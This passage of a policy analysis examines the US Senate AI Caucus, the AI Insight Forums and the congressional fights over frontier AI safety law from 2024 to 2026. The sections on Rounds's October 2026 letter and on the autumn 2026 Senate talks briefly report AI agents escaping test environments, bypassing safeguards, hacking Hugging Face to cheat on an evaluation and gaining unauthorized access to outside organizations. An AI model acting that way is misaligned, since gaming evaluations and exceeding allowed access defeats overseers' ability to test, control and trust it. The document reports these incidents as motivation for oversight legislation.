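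The attendee lists partly support the critics. Friends of the Earth and its partners said that 41 percent of participants were affiliated with the tech industry, which matches Miller's count of 44 out of 108 people after six forums. The table's broader count of business representatives comes to 44 percent across all nine forums. Business was the largest group but not a majority, and it included companies with opposing interests. At the copyright forum, film, music and news companies had reasons to oppose AI developers that wanted to train models on their work. At the workforce forum, unions had five speakers and business had four.

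At the opening forum, by contrast, about 60 percent of the people listed came from business, and two-thirds of the Senate attended. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who spoke at the fourth forum, told Miller that she was unhappy with the balance at the first but glad that later ones had been more diverse. By then, most senators had stopped coming. Critics of industry influence therefore have a stronger case if they focus on who spoke to the most senators than if they count participants across all the forums.

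Some of the other criticisms go too far. The shadow report treats AI's environmental effects as absent from the discussion, but Miller lists environmental risks among the subjects of the fourth forum, and the roadmap discusses AI's growing demand for energy. The four senators also could not commit $32 billion themselves, since Congress would have to appropriate it. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The group published the names of participants and links to written statements, but without a transcript the public cannot check which arguments the senators heard or how they responded.

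Schumer said the group had always meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*. Heinrich praised the first forum for bringing together people with very different perspectives without a partisan argument. Some participants outside industry also found the process useful. After the second forum, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Miller that Congress was paying attention, but that the important part would be writing legislation. Rumman Chowdhury, who had briefed the group, criticized the roadmap's gaps but doubted that the senators could have advanced specific legislation in an election year.

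These replies are a reasonable defense of the forums as education, but a less convincing defense of the roadmap's section on risk, because the group had heard from 17 experts on risk and still left the main choices to committees. After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in.

### From competitiveness to frontier risk

In July 2026 the caucus's page still described its mission in the founders' wording from 2019, including the promise of policy that "balances AI's risks and rewards." "Risks" could include those of frontier AI, but the page does not mention them. The old wording may only mean that no one thought to revise it, but it offers no evidence that the caucus adopted a new purpose.

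The introduction to the AI Working Group's roadmap names "potential doomsday scenarios" among the risks that brought the four senators together. The roadmap's appendix also says that experts at the eighth forum disagreed about "catastrophic and existential risks," although Roll Call wrote that the roadmap did not mention extinction risks. The subject had reached the Senate's leaders, even if it had little effect on their recommendations.

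Caucus member Mitt Romney had already gone further on April 16, 2024, when he joined Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King in proposing federal oversight of frontier models' hardware, development and deployment. The senators wanted to prevent biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks, and described their plan as the first congressional framework devoted to extreme AI risks (Senator Angus King's office, *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024). MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the plan but asked the senators to add the risk of people losing control of highly capable systems, even when no one intends harm.

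Romney's framework is the best evidence that a member of the caucus took frontier risk seriously before the roadmap appeared, but it is poor evidence about the caucus as a whole. None of his three partners is on the caucus's membership list, and *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, shows that the senators addressed their proposal to the AI Working Group. A month later, that group stopped short of endorsing the kind of federal oversight Romney wanted.

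The co-chairs' next large project was the American Science Acceleration Project, which Heinrich and Rounds announced on March 14, 2025, according to RealClearPolicy's *America's Innovation Slowdown Is in Crisis* (2025). They wanted to make American science ten times faster by 2030, using AI to aid discoveries in fields such as medicine, energy and materials. In *Heinrich, Rounds Seeking Public Input on Initiative to Accelerate Advancements*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, they asked the public for proposals on data, computing and AI, and on removing unnecessary barriers to innovation.

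Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who had spoken at the second forum, saw some hope in the project while the Trump administration was cutting research funding. But Nelson (2025) warned in *Ten times faster is not 10 times better* that acceleration alone would worsen existing weaknesses in American research. The project makes it hard to describe the two senators' thinking as a steady move from competitiveness to risk, although they could support it and still care about safety.

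Rounds put safety first in a letter of October 13, 2026. He and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on superintelligence, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes their warning that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards or taken other unexpected actions. The senators asked for faster work on safety standards and a national effort that included auditing and AI for cyber defense. They also wanted NIST's AI center, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test advanced models independently, with help from qualified outside testers.

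Several of these ideas were already in the roadmap that Rounds signed in 2024, but the letter was more urgent. The roadmap encouraged committees to consider how to develop testing, whereas the letter urged the administration to develop it in response to incidents that had already happened.

Rounds signed the letter as chairman of the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Heinrich did not sign it. Cantwell, who is not on the caucus's list, had outlined a plan for governing frontier AI about a week earlier (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The letter is good evidence of Rounds's concern about advanced AI, but the incidents and Cantwell's work explain that concern at least as well as anything he learned in the caucus.

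By then, senators outside the caucus were also organizing briefings on frontier risk. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sanders, who is not on the caucus's list, planned a private bipartisan session for September 16, 2026, with the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A week later, *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorized to use the more advanced tools at the center of the debate over regulation. Senators therefore still had to learn about those tools largely from other people, seven years after the caucus began.

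## The case that the caucus had little say over AI safety law

On this view, the caucus could help with research and defense measures that few people opposed, but others decided whether AI companies would face binding rules. Bills on private AI developers go mainly to the Senate Commerce Committee, and neither Heinrich nor Rounds sits on it. The majority leader chooses which bills get floor time, and the president can veto any bill that passes.

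### The committee bills of 2024

On July 31, 2024, about ten weeks after the AI Working Group published its roadmap, the Commerce Committee approved a group of AI bills. The CREATE AI Act was one. Four others dealt with testing or accountability:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given a permanent legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST to test advanced models. Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn sponsored it.
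- The VET AI Act, from Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, told NIST to write voluntary guidelines for outside auditors of AI systems.
- The TEST AI Act, led by Ben Ray Luján, would have set up government facilities for testing AI.
- The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, would have required reports from companies that use AI in decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and credit. It set stricter duties for the most sensitive uses, which the Commerce Department could enforce.

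Caucus members sponsored or cosponsored all four bills. However, the bill with the most force came from two senators outside the caucus, with Hickenlooper and Luján as cosponsors. A statement from its launch, archived by Vote Smart, called it a "commonsense framework" that would not hurt American competitiveness. Even this bill regulated particular uses of AI more than the development of frontier models, and the safety institute would have relied on companies' cooperation.

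None of the four became law. The committee voted just before the August recess in an election year, which left only a few working weeks before the election and the session after it. The House Science Committee approved its own version of the safety institute bill in September, but House leaders did not bring it to the floor. More than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress that October to put the institute into law by the end of the year. The final NDAA did not include that provision.

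Republicans then won the White House and the Senate. Ted Cruz, who favored much lighter regulation than Cantwell, was about to replace her as the committee's chair and had little reason to hurry her bills through. Schumer controlled the Senate floor throughout this period and had spent a year working on AI with both caucus co-chairs. This was their best chance to use their influence with him to get a vote on safety legislation.

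### The vote on state AI laws

By 2025 the main dispute was over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. That May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. Budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Commerce Committee, now chaired by Cruz, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition states had to meet to get federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes.

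The moratorium threatened the closest thing the country had to safety rules for frontier AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) singled out bills in California, New York and Michigan that would require major developers to publish plans for assessing risks and securing their models. California and New York both enacted versions of their bills later that year.

Cruz needed Republican votes, so he negotiated a shorter, five-year moratorium with Blackburn, who wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians. She withdrew her support a day later and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, so Heinrich and Rounds both voted for it.

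Their votes are weak evidence of their views on preemption or of the caucus's influence. Cruz also voted to strike the moratorium once his deal had collapsed. A senator could oppose this moratorium and still want a single national standard, and it was Blackburn, state officials and child safety groups who applied the pressure that ended the deal. House leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the NDAA later that year. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

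### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress did pass one law that year restricting a harmful use of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a valid request. Cruz and Klobuchar led the bill. When they introduced it in June 2024, the original cosponsors included five caucus members (Heinrich, Hickenlooper, Lummis, Rosen and Young) but not Rounds.

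The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 without a recorded vote. Negotiators put it into a large year-end spending deal, which collapsed after Trump and Elon Musk attacked it. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill in January 2025. The Senate passed it in February, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and Trump signed it on May 19. Melania Trump had campaigned for it.

Caucus members can claim some of the credit, although seven other senators signed on to Cruz's original bill. The law has little bearing on frontier AI. It punishes people who publish certain images and regulates the platforms that host them, and a developer can comply without testing a model for dangerous abilities.

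### The Senate talks of autumn 2026

The next serious attempt at a safety law began after AI agents broke out of their test environments. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the dangers of AI. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the resignation was a large part of the motivation for a bill that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating. Thune was by then majority leader and Cruz chaired the committee of jurisdiction, but none of the three is on the AI Caucus's list.

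Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026) in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also stop the release of certain models, but the federal courts would have a part in that decision. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

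On September 10 the senators seemed close enough to agreement to introduce a bill the following week (Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later Gold reported that they disagreed over how far the bill should go (Gold (2026), *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

Advocates of stronger rules were also dissatisfied with the direction of the debate. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and many others in a letter to Thune and Schumer calling for mandatory standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). A duty of care can fall well short of this, because it lets a company choose its own precautions and requires the government to show that they were unreasonable. It does spare Congress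 from writing detailed technical rules for a technology that may soon outgrow them.

The talks had stalled by the end of September. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. He and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the November election, which left only the short session afterward. On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress, none of which came from these talks.

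Heinrich and Rounds have no known role in the negotiations, and neither is publicly identified with the draft's main ideas. They could still have been involved, because senators often comment on drafts privately and Rounds represents South Dakota alongside Thune. Rounds's known intervention that autumn was the letter he and Cantwell sent to the White House in October about what the executive branch should do.

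Schatz, another founding caucus member, did try to pass a bill. He and Mark Warner of Virginia planned to go to the Senate floor to demand passage of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, one of the bills listed in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The act is probably the AI safety bill that, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026), a Republican objection blocked around October 1. Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate at about the same time, but by then an AI safety bill was too contentious to pass without objection.

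### What the main proposals would do

The strongest bills came from outside the caucus. The table compares the Senate draft and an earlier bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal with the three bills that Hashim and colleagues identified.

| Proposal | Sponsors or negotiators | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Independent organizations evaluate advanced models, and the government can block dangerous ones; no binding federal safety standards |
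| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model; independent organizations do the testing |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and models must meet federal safety standards |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Developers take part in an Energy Department testing program before deployment, or face fines of at least $1 million a day |
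| Draft from the Senate talks | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Developers have a duty of care, and the government can seek to block some models |

None of the six senators in the table is on the AI Caucus's membership list. One of the representatives, Beyer, is one of the chairs of the House AI Caucus.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. A year later, they were demanding a vote on what was probably the same bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing.

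They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newer bills. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let NIST's AI center limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

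The FRONTIER Act's history helps explain why agreement has been so difficult. It began as the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, another House AI Caucus chair. That version would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought such broad preemption would make it do more harm than good.

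Obernolte, Trahan and two more representatives from each party responded with a narrower bill on July 23, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Trahan's latest version does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. Sponsors risk losing Democrats and safety groups if their bill preempts state laws, and Republicans if it does not.

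### A second AI caucus in the House

On November 19, 2026, the day Jacobs released the outline of the SAFE AI Act, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. News reports put the membership at 26, including seven Republicans. Whitesides' announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), lists those 26 in addition to the three co-chairs, for a total of 29 members, eight of them Republicans.

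The new caucus plans to draft safety bills and endorse existing bipartisan ones. After a serious AI incident, it would quickly bring developers, experts and officials together to brief lawmakers. It also wants to give those outside the committees of jurisdiction a way to contribute. Its members include all three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, as well as Trahan and Obernolte.

Whitesides told Politico that his caucus was needed because most other groups in the House focus on educating members or on writing bills within one party (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). He had an interest in making his caucus sound different, and his claim is too strong if it covers individual members' work, because leaders of the House AI Caucus have sponsored bipartisan bills for years, including the House version of the CREATE AI Act. It is more persuasive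 if it covers only what the groups do in their own names. Whitesides was talking only about the House, but the Senate AI Caucus fits his description in one respect, since it has no public record of endorsing a frontier safety bill.

The House group began about six weeks before the end of the Congress, and it has not yet shown that an explicit focus on safety produces laws.

### Other explanations for the failure

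Defenders of the caucus can call it unfair to blame a group without formal power for failing to pass a law. Thune and Cruz had formal power, and their talks still stalled. Giving the caucus such power might therefore have changed little while the parties disagreed about what a law should contain.

Preemption is the best single explanation for the deadlock in 2025 and 2026. It affected the budget bill, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft. It explains less about 2024, when the Commerce Committee's bills contained no comparable moratorium and ran out of time.

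Presidential opposition also mattered. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's continuing resistance to regulation. A Republican senator who backed a strong bill risked a fight with the president, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. But Biden was president when the 2024 bills failed. By December 2026, the Trump administration was also asking more of AI companies. Its task force on superintelligence had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

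Safety bills had little time to pass in both election years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, including one with audit and incident-reporting requirements for advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. House leaders' priorities also contributed to the delay, since the leaders could have scheduled votes.

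These explanations account for the missing law better than any failure by the caucus does, but they do not show that the caucus influenced the debate. Beyer and Obernolte also lead an informal AI caucus. They faced the same president and the same dispute over preemption, yet both put their names to detailed frontier safety proposals. Heinrich and Rounds have focused their joint efforts on computing resources for researchers and faster scientific progress.

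The Senate caucus may also have had no common position to promote. In December 2024, Romney followed his framework from earlier that year with a bill to create a Commerce Department office that would review frontier models. Maggie Hassan, another caucus member, joined him, but the Congress ended two weeks later and Romney retired. In June 2025, Lummis proposed a very different bill, which would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they published information about how their models work. Such divisions extended well beyond the caucus. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties. If the bipartisan caucus had taken a side, it would have risked losing some of its members, and it already had few Republicans.
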